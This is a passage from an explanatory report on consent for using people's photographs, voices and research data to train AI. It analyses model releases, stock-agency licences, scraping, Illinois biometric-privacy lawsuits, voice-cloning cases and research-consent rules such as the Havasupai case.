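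Another case in the Beijing court's collection shows that a person who is no longer recognisable can still win a claim over personal information. Liao made popular short videos in historical costume. A company turned them into templates for a face-swapping app, which let paying users put another face on Liao's body. The court rejected Liao's claim over likeness because viewers would not identify Liao in the altered videos. But the company had infringed Liao's rights over personal information by collecting and processing videos containing Liao's face, without consent, in order to replace it. The company had to apologise and pay compensation for emotional distress.

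A similar argument might help someone whose picture or recording was used to train a general model, because it depends on what the company did with the file and doesn't require the product to resemble anyone.

### From a photographer's studio to an image generator

Stock photographs usually pass through at least as many people and companies as Yin's recording did, but the paperwork is different. Suppose that Ruth posed in 2016 for a photographer who sells pictures through a stock agency, which licenses them to advertisers, publishers and other customers. She signed a model release, and the photographer uploaded the pictures under the agency's contributor terms. Years later, the agency uses them to train an image generator or licenses them to a company that does.

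Traditional releases are broad. The US Department of Energy's *Model Release* gives the photographer an "irrevocable, perpetual and unrestricted" right to use and publish pictures of the model, even "distorted in character or form". In a release form available in 2024 for Adobe's stock service, the model permits "any and all use whatsoever", except pornographic or illegal use, and gives up any right to inspect the pictures, approve their uses or receive further payment. The form does not mention AI.

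These documents also give permission to later users, which Yin's contract apparently did not. The Adobe form defines the "Artist" who receives the model's permission to include the photographer's licensees and successors. Ruth would therefore be permitting uses by companies she had never heard of, and the agency would not be trying to pass on a permission the photographer lacked. It is less clear whether "any and all use whatsoever" includes training, and the arguments about old, broad grants apply to that question. The form's examples are art, advertising, promotion, marketing and packaging, which all involve showing people the picture.

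Chinese law would give Ruth some help, because under Article 1021 of the Civil Code, courts resolve doubts about a contract to use someone's likeness in that person's favour. *Yin* would not settle the matter, because it concerned a copyright owner's powers rather than a release in which the person pictured permits every use.

Getty Images changed its model release form in March 2022, before most people had heard of image generators. PetaPixel's *Getty Images Launches First Model Release That Covers AI and Biometrics* (2022) reported that Getty wanted the whole industry to adopt the new form. Input's *Getty's new model contract finally factors in biometric data rights* quotes the form, in which models agree that others may use their pictures to "develop and improve machine learning algorithms, artificial intelligence, and other technologies". Models also accept the use of their biometric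 data, though not to identify them individually.

When Getty Images (2022) announced the form, it quoted its lawyer Paul Reinitz, who said that the industry had to ensure it had "obtained the model's permission to use their image and data in this manner". This weakens the case for relying on an older release, because Reinitz was describing a permission that agencies still needed to get, although Getty could reply that it was only clarifying the position.

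The photographer's agreement with the agency is a separate document that the model does not sign. Adobe (2016) took a licence to use contributors' work for purposes including "developing new features and services", and Adobe (2024) used the same words. Between these two versions, Adobe released Firefly, its family of generative AI models, and trained the first commercial Firefly model partly on Adobe Stock pictures. Adobe says in its help pages for contributors, updated in September 2026, that its existing terms permitted this. Shutterstock relies on a similar clause about new features and products to include contributors' pictures in the datasets it sells for training. Such clauses can settle what the photographer has permitted, but they cannot extend Ruth's permission.

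The last document in the chain is the licence between the agency and its customer. Shutterstock licenses its datasets for training only, so a developer may not put the pictures in an advertisement. In an announcement about its expanded datasets, Shutterstock named OpenAI, Runway and the voice company ElevenLabs among the businesses it supplies. The labels attached to a picture may include the model's age, gender and ethnicity, partly taken from her release, but Shutterstock never shares the release or her identity. This protects her privacy, but it also means that the developer cannot read what she agreed to or ask her.

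Under Getty Images' licence, updated in April 2026, customers who buy an ordinary picture may not use it for AI training without special authorisation. For pictures with a model release, Getty "does not represent or warrant that consent has been obtained for such uses". Getty does promise that ordinary uses of royalty-free pictures will not violate anyone's right of privacy or publicity. It evidently does not assume that a signed release covers AI, though part of the reason for the disclaimer may be that it does not want to be liable for customers who break the rules. A company that negotiates a training licence may get a better promise.

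### Who gets paid, and who can refuse

The agencies keep most of the new money and pass some to photographers. Shutterstock pays contributors an average of 20% of what it receives for data licences, divided according to how much of their material is in each dataset. Adobe pays a yearly bonus at its own discretion. The fourth bonus, in September 2026, depended on how many of a contributor's works Adobe had considered for training over the previous year and how often customers had licensed them.

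Getty promised in September 2023 to pay contributors whose pictures it trained on. More than a year later, *Where's the Pay* (2024), a post on the contributor's blog Brutally Honest Microstock, complained that no money had arrived, although Adobe and Shutterstock were paying. By April 2025, Getty had told AIwire (2025) that contributors receive a continuing percentage of what its generator earns. A Getty executive told Digiday that its deal to supply pictures for a new model by the design company Picsart also includes recurring payments.

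None of these schemes gives a share to the person in the picture. Models get whatever the photographer agreed to give them for the session, and the release normally rules out anything more. Five Minute Fotos' *Image Release Form*, whose AI clause has the same wording as Getty's, defines the payment as "$1 or something else of value". A professional model would usually get much more, but as a fee for the shoot.

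| Step | Who gets paid | Can the person pictured refuse AI training? |
|---|---|---|
| Model to photographer, by release | The model, once | Yes, by not signing, but an old form may not mention AI |
| Photographer to agency, by contributor terms | The photographer, through royalties or bonuses | No. At Shutterstock the photographer can opt out, and at Adobe Stock nobody can |
| Agency to developer, by data licence | The agency, which may share the money with photographers | No |

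A model could try crossing out the AI clause, as Frederic Jennings, a privacy lawyer who called Getty's form "a pretty huge rights grab", suggested in Vice's *You Can Now Sign Away Rights to Your Biometric Data*. But she may lose the job if she does, because Shutterstock does not accept releases with crossed-out text and a photographer who wants to sell there needs a clean one. So she can refuse AI training only by also refusing the ordinary sale of her picture. She also has to be told about AI training before she can refuse it. In its *Model release requirements*, updated in June 2026, Adobe asks photographers to tell the model that Adobe Stock is a global platform and to check that she still consents, but does not ask them to mention AI training.

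Getty Images published a privacy document for human models in 2022. Under its terms, Getty uses their personal data to train machine learning models only if they signed a release covering sensitive data. Depending on where they live, they may later withdraw that consent. Withdrawal does not affect what Getty has already done, and Getty may go on using the pictures, without the sensitive data, as the release allows. A model's face therefore stays in the collection after she withdraws, though she might reasonably expect it to be removed.

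### Few rulings on photographed people

Few courts seem to have ruled on the use of people's photographs in AI training, and the closest cases, including Liao's, involve pictures that did not come from stock agencies. In the United States, two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon in 2020 after their faces turned up in a collection of about a million Flickr photographs, which IBM had assembled to make face recognition less biased. They relied on an Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting facial measurements. In 2022 a federal judge ruled for both companies because the relevant conduct had not taken place in Illinois, so he did not have to decide whether anyone had consented.

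Stock models are also unlikely to find out that their pictures are in a dataset, because customers do not learn their names and most training collections are not public. Those who do find out may have signed away their claim, since the Adobe release covers claims for "invasion of privacy or publicity". And if the generator never produces a recognisable picture of them, a claim based on likeness would probably fail, as Liao's did. A lack of successful lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that models are content.

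### Licensed pictures and scraped ones

The agencies compare their system with scraping, in which a developer copies pictures from the internet without asking anyone. Their trade association, the Digital Media Licensing Association, told the US Copyright Office that its members had spent decades building libraries that are easy to license and that share revenue with creators. It argued that scraping breaks copyright law and produces competitors to the libraries the pictures came from. Shutterstock adds in its ethical principles that photographers can opt out of data deals and that only about 1% have done so.

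For the people in the pictures, licensing through an agency is in some ways better than scraping. A stock model at least knew that strangers would buy her picture for purposes she could not predict, and she usually got something for it. When a program copies someone's holiday photograph from a website, that person has not agreed to any sale. Agencies also keep records. Shutterstock has a database of every item in every dataset it has sold, so it could in principle find a particular model's pictures and then pay her or tell developers to leave them out in future. A developer with billions of scraped pictures would have trouble doing any of that.

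The person pictured was never asked about AI. "Licensed" in the agencies' documents mostly means that the photographer has granted rights, and the 1% who opted out are also photographers. Even for photographers, the figure is hard to interpret, because contributors who haven't noticed the setting can't be distinguished from those who approve. There is no opt-out figure for the people pictured, because nobody gave them a setting to change.

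The agencies could answer that a model who signs a release for "any and all use whatsoever" has already agreed to every use. As with Ruth's audiobook, that argument is stronger for general training than for a digital replica. A stock model expects to appear in an advertisement for a bank, but she doesn't expect someone to generate new pictures of her in places she has never been.

Companies can ask people directly for permission, at least for new pictures. In 2023 the company vAIsual launched datasets of videos in which the people filmed had signed releases for the use of their biometric data, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). This costs more than reusing an existing archive, and it cannot help with the hundreds of millions of pictures that agencies already hold.

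Another proposal would attach the permission to the person instead of the file. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) describes the Human Consent Standard, under which people state in machine-readable form whether AI systems may use their work or identity without conditions, on certain terms, or not at all. The statement is meant to apply to an identity "wherever it appears", so Ruth would not have to find every company that holds her portrait. A developer would still have to identify the unnamed woman reading in the photograph as Ruth, which might mean running face recognition on her without her consent. Developers can also ignore the register of these statements unless a law or contract obliges them to check it.

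## Whether publishing a recording permits training on it

Stock models signed a release, even if it didn't mention AI. Developers also collect recordings they find online, without a contract with anyone. Suppose a second software company downloads the free preview of Ruth's audiobook from a bookshop's website, without contacting her publisher, and trains a speech model on it. The company has no licence for a court to interpret, so it can only argue that the recording was public.

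### What publication gives away

In June 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, told CNBC that since the 1990s people had understood material on the open web to be fair use. He compared it to "freeware", but said the case was less certain for websites that expressly forbid scraping.

This view can mean two things. The first is that people who publish a recording thereby consent to every lawful use of it, which is hard to defend on any of the philosophical accounts of consent. A preview is evidence that the public may listen to Ruth, and perhaps quote or review her, but it is poor evidence that she wants her voice used to train a speech model. If the preview appeared in 2026, she probably knew that developers collect such files, but knowing about a practice is not consenting to it, just as people who park on the street don't consent to car theft. In any case, the bookshop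 put the preview online, not Ruth.

The second version is that nobody needs Ruth's consent, because publication leaves her no claim against people who only analyse what they hear. This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on what she intended. A linguist can measure her vowels and a drama teacher can play the preview to a class without asking her. Speech recognition also works badly for groups whose voices are missing from the training data, so requiring everyone's permission could make it worse for some of them.

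EU copyright law partly supports this view. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use, for instance in machine-readable form. But the rights holder may be Ruth's publisher, and the exception removes only copyright objections.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Patients, for example, expect their doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist but not with their employer. She therefore rejects the assumption that information is either private or free for anyone to use. She set out this theory, called contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and developed it in *Privacy in Context* (2010). It describes each flow of information by five features,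 and a change in any of them can break the norms.

| Feature | A customer plays the preview | A developer trains on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | Ruth | Ruth |
| Who sends it | The bookshop | The bookshop, perhaps without knowing |
| Who receives it | A possible buyer | A software company |
| What kind of information it is | A reading of the novel | Measurements of her speech |
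| On what terms | To listen before buying | To copy, measure and keep |

A departure from the norms counts against a new practice but isn't decisive. Nissenbaum then asks whose interests and freedoms the practice affects, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Audiobooks exist so that people can hear books and the people who make them can earn a living. A replica made from the preview serves these purposes badly, because it uses an advertisement for Ruth's work to replace her. General training is harder to judge, since it may improve speech recognition for people with her accent but may also help build a competitor.

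Developers can object that contextual integrity doesn't specify which setting supplies the norms. Search engines have copied web pages automatically since the 1990s, so collection by machines is arguably a long-standing norm of the web, whatever narrators expect. But a search engine sends people to the recording, while a speech model can make it unnecessary. The theory is also little help with the narrators' main objection to general training, lost work, because that isn't really a complaint about information. It explains much better why a public recording is not an invitation to clone the speaker.

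### A million faces from Flickr

An open licence is a better basis for reuse than publication alone, because somebody has granted permission. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, the collection of Flickr photographs that later led to the lawsuits against Microsoft and Amazon. IBM took the pictures from a larger Yahoo collection under Creative Commons licences, which let anyone reuse a work on stated conditions, such as crediting the photographer. IBM's researchers added estimates of age and gender, and measurements of each face, including the distances between features.

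NBC News reported in March 2019 that people in the photographs had not known about the collection. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but photographers had to send links to the pictures, and IBM had not published a list of the ones it had used.

Ryan Merkley, then the head of Creative Commons, responded that the licences were designed to loosen copyright restrictions and were not a good tool for protecting privacy or regulating AI research. If a use needs copyright permission, a licence gives it to anyone who meets its conditions. Some licences exclude commercial use, so a company might still have to show that its research was non-commercial.

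But the photographer grants the licence, and the person in the picture has usually signed nothing. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences states that they do not license privacy or publicity rights. Flickr used version 2.0, which lacks that statement but offers the work "as-is", so the photographer does not promise that anyone in the picture agreed. In 2007 Virgin Mobile Australia used a Flickr picture of a Texas teenager, Alison Chang, in an advertising campaign. The photographer's licence allowed commercial use, but Chang's family sued. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case because it had no jurisdiction over the Australian company, so it did not decide how the licence affected her rights.

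People who publish recordings of themselves under a Creative Commons licence may give up more than people who appear in someone else's work. Under version 4.0, licensors agree not to assert their own privacy and publicity rights, as far as is necessary for others to use the work as the licence allows. So a narrator who released her own reading on these terms would have a weaker objection to training than a wedding guest in somebody else's photograph.

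People sued over Diversity in Faces despite the open licences. In 2020 Judge Charles Kocoras let most of the claims against IBM go ahead (Biometric Update, *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*). In December 2024 a California judge let a reduced version of a similar suit against Google proceed (Konnath, 2024, *Google Must Face Trimmed BIPA Suit Over IBM Dataset*). Both rulings came before any trial, and both cases relied on the same Illinois law as the suits against Microsoft and Amazon.

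### What the Illinois law requires

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) took effect in 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before a company collects any of these from someone, it must:

- tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data;
- state in writing the specific purpose and how long it will keep the data; and
- get a written release from the person.

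The company must also publish a policy for keeping and destroying the data, and the Act restricts selling or disclosing it. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one, as Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains.

The Act has no general exception for published material. Clearview AI, which made face scans from billions of public photographs, argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected its work, but in 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss the case against it. For biometric data, both versions of the publication view are therefore inconsistent with the Act. People in Illinois keep a claim after they publish and can give it up only by a written release for a stated purpose.

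Under other laws, companies can still rely on their users' agreements. In September 2026 a judge dismissed a California voiceprint suit against Meta because the user had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). Developers that find recordings online usually have no such agreement with the narrators.

### Nine lawsuits in Chicago

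Between 11 and 13 May 2026, a group of Illinois narrators, journalists and podcasters sued Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung in federal court in Chicago. Most earlier cases under the Act concerned employees' fingerprints, as Meisel (2026) explains in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*. In the first settlement over voiceprints, in 2023, Whole Foods paid $300,000 to 330 warehouse workers who had accused it of using voiceprints to verify their identities.

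The new plaintiffs include Carol Marin, who has worked in broadcast journalism for five decades, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. Their lawyers allege in Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026) that ElevenLabs took published recordings from other companies' platforms, extracted a voiceprint from each one and built these voiceprints into its speech models. They allege that it did this without telling, asking or paying the speakers.

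The complaint also points out that ElevenLabs already asks for permission in another part of its business. In November 2025 it opened a marketplace where Michael Caine, and the estates of people such as Maya Angelou, must approve each commercial use of their voices. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the marketplace sells recognisable replicas, and a company could need permission for those without needing it for general training. But the lawyers also quote ElevenLabs' privacy policy, in which the company accepts that the law may treat its users' voice data as biometric. That makes it harder for ElevenLabs to argue that its technology has nothing to do with biometrics.

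If the plaintiffs win, the damages could be very large. They argue that people can recover separately under each of the five parts of the Act that a company violated, which would allow up to $25,000 per person for reckless or intentional violations. Their lawyers believe ElevenLabs trained on hundreds of thousands of speakers, although Illinois law would cover only some of them. The law professor Matthew Kugler observes in ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law* that suing under the Act may also let plaintiffs avoid the fair use defence.

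The plaintiffs' most immediate problem is that they don't know what the companies trained on. They make many of their allegations "on information and belief", meaning they have reasons to believe them but no direct knowledge. In Meta's case, they say their recordings match a "profile" of training data Meta described in public documents, according to MediaPost's *Voice Actors Sue Tech Companies Over AI Training*.

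Google and Meta asked the judges to dismiss the cases against them in late July 2026. Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?* summarises the arguments. Both companies say the plaintiffs have not alleged facts showing that their recordings were used to train any model. Google adds that a model can produce natural speech without anyone making voiceprints, and that nobody claims to recognise a plaintiff in its synthetic voices.

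The companies are right that access to a recording doesn't prove they used it, but only they know what they used, so a strict rule would reward them for keeping their training data secret. For a similar reason, Judge Oetken let Lehrman and Sage rely on general descriptions of AI, but Lovo had already admitted making its clones from their recordings. The narrators have no such admission from Google or Meta.

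Neither judge appears to have ruled by early December 2026. In a parallel suit over Facebook and Instagram photographs, Meta has also argued that users cannot show it trained on their particular pictures, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*.

### The YouTube licence

Independent musicians have brought a similar case against Google over Lyria, its music generator. Because they uploaded their songs to YouTube themselves, Google can rely on YouTube's terms as well as the fact of publication. Those terms let YouTube and its affiliates reproduce uploaded content and prepare derivative works from it, and Google (2026) argues in its motion to dismiss that this licence covers training.

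However, a footnote in the motion places the biometric claim outside the licence, because the Act requires a separate and specific written release. Google argues instead that federal copyright law overrides the Illinois claim because the musicians are really complaining about the use of their recordings. If courts accept that argument, a company with a copyright licence could avoid the Act's consent rule for much of the audio it trains on. The argument seems doubtful, because copyright and the Act protect different things. A recording's owner can license copies of it without having any right to take biometric measurements of the singer.

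The YouTube licence is a weaker defence against narrators' claims because a publisher or broadcaster may have uploaded the recording. The uploader could not have signed a biometric release for the narrator without her authorisation.

### When a measurement becomes a voiceprint

The Act doesn't define "voiceprint". Suppose a developer runs Ruth's preview through a speaker encoder, which turns each clip into 192 numbers. The developer uses the numbers to teach a model to keep different voices apart, never compares them with anyone's, and deletes them when training ends. The central dispute in the Illinois cases is whether a developer who does this has collected a voiceprint.

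Google argues that a voiceprint must record what is unique about a person's voice and be able to identify that person. It says the musicians describe something else in their own account of Lyria, in which Google removed the artists' names, cut the recordings into short coded units and taught a model to predict the next unit. Google adds that the musicians have not identified any voiceprint in Magenta RealTime, a related model that anyone can download and inspect. The musicians cite the privacy notice of ProducerAI, another Google music product, which says that its models "may extract a biometric voiceprint from your vocal recording". Google replies that the notice concerns recordings users upload, not training data.

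Courts have come closest to the question in cases about other technologies.

| Case | Data | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter v. McDonald's* | Speech of drive-through customers | Motion to dismiss | Claim could proceed |
| *Zellmer v. Meta* | "Face signatures" computed from photographs | Summary judgment | Not biometric data, because they could not identify anyone |
| *Delgado v. Meta* | Speech on Facebook and Messenger | Summary judgment | Disputed facts, so Meta's request failed |
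| *Zaluda v. Apple* | Requests to the voice assistant Siri | Class certification | Users may sue as a group |

In *Carpenter*, the judge let the claim proceed in 2022 because the plaintiff alleged that McDonald's system combined measurements such as pitch, accent and volume to recognise repeat customers. The judge said that none of these alone could identify a person.

*Delgado* helps the narrators more, because it does not require that the speaker was actually identified. Judge Susan Illston ruled in May 2026 that the question was whether Meta could have used the plaintiff's voice data to identify her. Meta had systems that could link recordings to users' accounts, and it did not matter that the plaintiff had never enrolled her voice for recognition. Illston declined to say when a recording becomes a voiceprint. The ruling became public in June, according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of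 identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026).

*Zellmer*, a 2024 federal appeals court decision, helps developers. It held that Meta's face signatures fell outside the Act because they could not identify anyone. The man who sued didn't use Facebook, but his friends had uploaded pictures of him. Narrators in an unlabelled training set are in a similar position, because the developer may have no named record to match them with. However, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stressed in an earlier order in *Delgado* that the *Zellmer* judges had detailed evidence about how Meta made and stored the signatures. A judge who has seen only a complaint cannot easily reach the same conclusion about a speech model.

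"Could identify" is also ambiguous. The most plausible reading is that a company collects a voiceprint when it has actually made the measurements and they are good enough to pick out the speaker. The Act can't require data that identifies people by itself, because a list of numbers, like a fingerprint, identifies someone only when compared with another. But if it were enough that a company could make a voiceprint from a recording, every podcast archive would count as a biometric database.

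On that reading, the developer with the speaker encoder has probably collected Ruth's voiceprint. Saygili and colleagues used voiceprints to verify speakers with error rates of about half a percent, and a voiceprint is no different when a developer uses it for synthesis. According to Duane Morris' *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class* (2026), the plaintiffs in *Zaluda* similarly argue that Siri produces lists of features to work out what people say, and that these lists could also identify the speakers. The court accepted this as a plausible basis for a class action but has not decided that it is true. A developer could still argue that it never knew whose voice it was measuring, though audiobook files usually come with the narrator's name.

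A model like Lyria is a harder case because, by Google's description, nobody computes a separate list for each singer. The model can still contain information about the speaker. Researchers have found that a simple program can often tell speakers apart using the internal features of speech models trained without speaker labels. No court seems to have decided whether the Act covers information that somebody would still have to extract.

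The complaint against ElevenLabs makes both kinds of allegation. It alleges that the company extracted a voiceprint from each recording, and that the voiceprints now exist in the models' internal numbers, not in a database from which the company could delete them. The second allegation makes the harm sound permanent but is harder to prove, because an expert would have to show that the finished model can distinguish Dorcus from other narrators. The first would be enough for the consent claim, since the duty to get a release applies when the company collects the data, regardless of later use.

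A good reason to apply the duty so early is that a company with an accurate measurement of someone's voice can start using it for identification without contacting that person again. But developers would need releases from people who face little risk of identification, including people they cannot find. A law aimed only at misuse would avoid that burden, but speakers would have to discover the misuse before they could object.

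### Claims about recognisable voices

Three other cases concern synthetic voices that people say they recognise. In August 2024 the audiobook narrators Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, together with authors and a publisher, sued ElevenLabs in Delaware. According to the later complaint by Marin's group, the Delaware plaintiffs alleged that ElevenLabs had used their audiobooks to make two of its standard voices, "Bella" and "Adam". The parties settled on confidential terms in August 2025, so the court never decided whether the voices came from the audiobooks or whether ElevenLabs had needed permission.

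David Greene, a former host on the American radio network NPR, is suing Google over the male voice in NotebookLM, which turns documents into podcast-style conversations. He says the voice imitates his, while Google says it hired a professional actor. A federal judge sent the case back to a California state court after comparing it to *Midler v. Ford*, the 1988 appeal ruling that let Bette Midler go to trial over a sound-alike singer in a car advertisement. As Hussain (2026) explains in *Greene v. Google LLC*, the judge held that copyright law did not displace Greene's claims because they were about his voice, and any copying of recordings was only a means of imitating it. The ruling is an obstacle for Google's argument in the musicians' case, although the judge was not considering the Illinois law.

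*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that the state court overruled Google's demurrer in October 2026. A demurrer argues that a claim would fail even if all the alleged facts were true, so Greene may now try to prove his allegations. The court has not found that the voice is his or that Google trained on his broadcasts. Greene may not need to prove training, since the imitator in Midler's case was a human singer.

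The Japanese voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda obtained a judgment over a TikTok account that had used a voice like his deep baritone to narrate more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal. The account had over 200,000 subscribers by November 2025. On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court held that a voice, like a portrait, is a symbol of someone's personality, as Yamaguchi reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case*. The defence had argued that the voice was AI-generated and merely sounded like Tsuda's. The court found that using the voice without permission, with the obvious aim of exploiting its commercial appeal, infringed his publicity rights. The court rejected Tsuda's demand to delete the videos because the account had already closed.

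The ruling concerned the finished videos, not the training of the model that produced the voice. It also relied on commercial appeal, so it may be less useful to a skilled narrator like Ruth, whose voice is not famous. Japanese copyright law generally lets developers copy published works for data analysis without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. A well-known actor in Japan may therefore be able to stop a clone of his voice but not the use of his recordings for training.

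## Research participants and patients

Unlike narrators, people who record for a study are usually paid little or nothing and take part because they want the research to succeed. Patients often sign nothing about research, because hospitals and surgeries collect their data while treating them.

Suppose that in 2015 Ruth recorded sentences for a university study of regional accents. The university still has the recordings, and another team wants to train a speech model on them. Whether the team has to ask her depends mainly on the kind of consent the university relies on.

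| Kind of consent | How it works | What it means for Ruth's recording |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | The participant agrees to one described study | The team has to ask her again |
| Broad | The participant agrees to a described range of future research | The team can go ahead if training a speech model is within the range |
| Dynamic | The participant hears about new uses, usually online, and can change her choices | Ruth gets a message about the speech model and accepts or refuses |
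| Waived | An ethics committee lets researchers proceed without asking | Ruth probably never hears about it |

"Waived consent" is a misleading name because nobody has consented. The committee has released the researchers from their duty to ask for consent. On Manson and O'Neill's account, only Ruth can waive a duty that others owe to her, so the committee's waiver needs some other justification, such as the value of the research and the low risk to her.

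The best argument for broad consent is that many participants want to give it. Someone who donates a recording to science may not care which hypothesis it is used to test. If every new study needs specific consent from each participant, researchers will lose the use of recordings from people who have moved or died, and the people they can still reach may differ from the rest in ways that distort the results. Participants who give broad consent also keep some protection, because a committee can review later projects and they can usually withdraw.

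However, a committee can judge whether a project is lawful and well designed, but it cannot know whether Ruth would object to it. Broad forms also tend to omit what participants may care about most, such as who will profit. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities*, a systematic review of 38 sets of guidelines, found that some vaguely recommend broad consent for "future research", which can leave researchers to interpret the limits themselves. This is a stronger objection to vague forms than to broad consent itself, since a form could mention "AI models that generate speech" without specifying individual projects.

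Dynamic consent avoids much of this problem, but participants have to keep reading their messages. Many will stop, and researchers must then decide whether to treat silence as consent. A refusal is also much more effective before training than after it.

### The American research rules

The main American rules on research with people are in part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Their core, known as the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies carry out or fund. Under the old version, if the original consent form did not adequately describe a new study, researchers could find the participants and ask for their consent, get an ethics committee to waive consent, or remove the identifiers (Congressional Research Service, 2017).

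The revised rule added broad consent, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2018) allows only for storing, maintaining and reusing identifiable information or biological samples. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the consent form must describe in general terms the types of research, the information involved, whether researchers might share it, and the kinds of institutions that might use it. Researchers who obtain broad consent can qualify for two exemptions from the ordinary rules, set out by the US health department (HHS), and then need only a limited committee review.

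Some universities don't use the new broad consent option. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* explains that it would need a sophisticated tracking system, while researchers can already use specific consent, waivers or de-identification. Tracking is needed partly because a committee may not waive consent for the identifiable data of someone who has refused broad consent. A university that asks Ruth and is refused therefore has fewer options than one that never asked her, which gives universities an unfortunate incentive not to ask.

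The easiest way for the team to reuse Ruth's data is to remove her identifiers. Research on de-identified data is outside the Common Rule, as Bloomberg Law's *SACHRP Releases Guidance on Broad Consent Under Revised Common Rule* notes, so the team needs neither her consent nor a waiver. Consent forms must now tell participants whether their data might be de-identified and reused, and must mention possible commercial profit where it applies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). One sentence about "future research" can meet the first requirement without mentioning AI. EU law also restricts research less than most other uses, subject to its own conditions.

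Developers already build generative models of medical records without asking patients. *Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (2026) trains a model to predict what will happen at a patient's next visit, using de-identified records from a pool of about 1.29 million patients at NYU Langone Health in New York. An ethics board waived consent for *TWICE* (2026), which simulates how intensive-care patients' conditions change over time. In Britain, *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) did not seek consent because the study was retrospective and the data were anonymised.

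Asking people for consent limits the size of a dataset. According to *TWICE*, the model Delphi-2M was trained on data from 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers, who gave broad consent to health research. Another model, CoMET, was trained on the records of 118 million patients in 310 health systems.

### Why removing a name does not remove a voice

Even if the university deletes Ruth's name from its files, her voice remains in them. HIPAA, the main US medical privacy law, lets hospitals de-identify records by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including voiceprints and full-face photographs. The law doesn't specify whether an ordinary recording contains a voiceprint, and the Illinois lawsuits raise much the same question. Under the Common Rule, the test is instead whether the researcher can readily find out who the person is.

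Anyone with a speaker encoder could compare the accent study with published audiobooks and probably find Ruth, even if they had never heard of her. A match requires a second recording with a name attached, so a professional narrator is easier to identify than someone who has never put their voice online. The recording may also reveal more than the speaker's identity. *The Man Behind the Sound* (2025) studies how AI agents can infer private attributes from audio, including from indirect clues.

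Software can disguise a voice, but a disguise strong enough to prevent identification may also remove the features that an accent study or a speech model needs. Brain scans can also identify people, because they show the outline of the face. In a 2019 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Schwarz and colleagues used face recognition software to match photographs of 84 volunteers with their brain scans. The software's top match was correct for 70 of them.

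The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* explains that the revised Common Rule requires agencies to re-examine regularly what counts as identifiable, partly because of such methods. Even perfect anonymity would protect participants only from harms that depend on someone recognising them. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* points out that research can also stigmatise a whole group, or break the trust of people who gave samples for another purpose.

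### The Havasupai samples

In 1989, members of the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, asked an anthropologist at Arizona State University why diabetes was becoming more common among them. Between 1990 and 1994, the university's researchers took blood from about 400 people, according to *Perspective Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* ("AI/AN" means American Indian and Alaska Native). The consent form said the researchers would "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but members believed the study was only about diabetes.

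The researchers didn't find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for. The university's scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, attended a dissertation presentation at the university and learned that the research had used her sample.

The tribe sued in 2004. According to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*, the university's ethics committee had approved studies of both diabetes and schizophrenia, but tribe members said nobody had made the schizophrenia research clear to them and that they would have refused it. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, returning the samples and paying $700,000 to 41 members.

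The university could say that the form covered schizophrenia because it is a behavioural disorder, but not that it covered migration, which isn't a disorder. Even for schizophrenia, the form was only part of the evidence. *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* reports that the tribal council had authorised research on diabetes and that the researchers mentioned only diabetes to members. (It gives a lower number of samples, about 230, and says the researchers did not get written informed consent.) On Dougherty's evidential account, those conversations count as much as the form, and a researcher who knew about them should have asked again.

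Removing names would not have helped, because the migration studies reached conclusions about the Havasupai as a whole. In *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, law professor Hank Greely explains that the tribe believes its ancestors were created in the canyon, while the research supported an origin in Asia.

The case settled, so no court ruled on how far the consent extended. The case is a precedent in research ethics more than in law, but it applies fairly directly to old speech recordings. If Ruth's form allowed "research on speech" while the researcher talked only about accents, the university would have much the same argument for training a speech model as Arizona State had for studying schizophrenia.

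### Volunteers in the speech datasets

Volunteers supplied two of the best-known sources of training data for synthetic speech, and in both cases their permission is broader than Ruth's would be.

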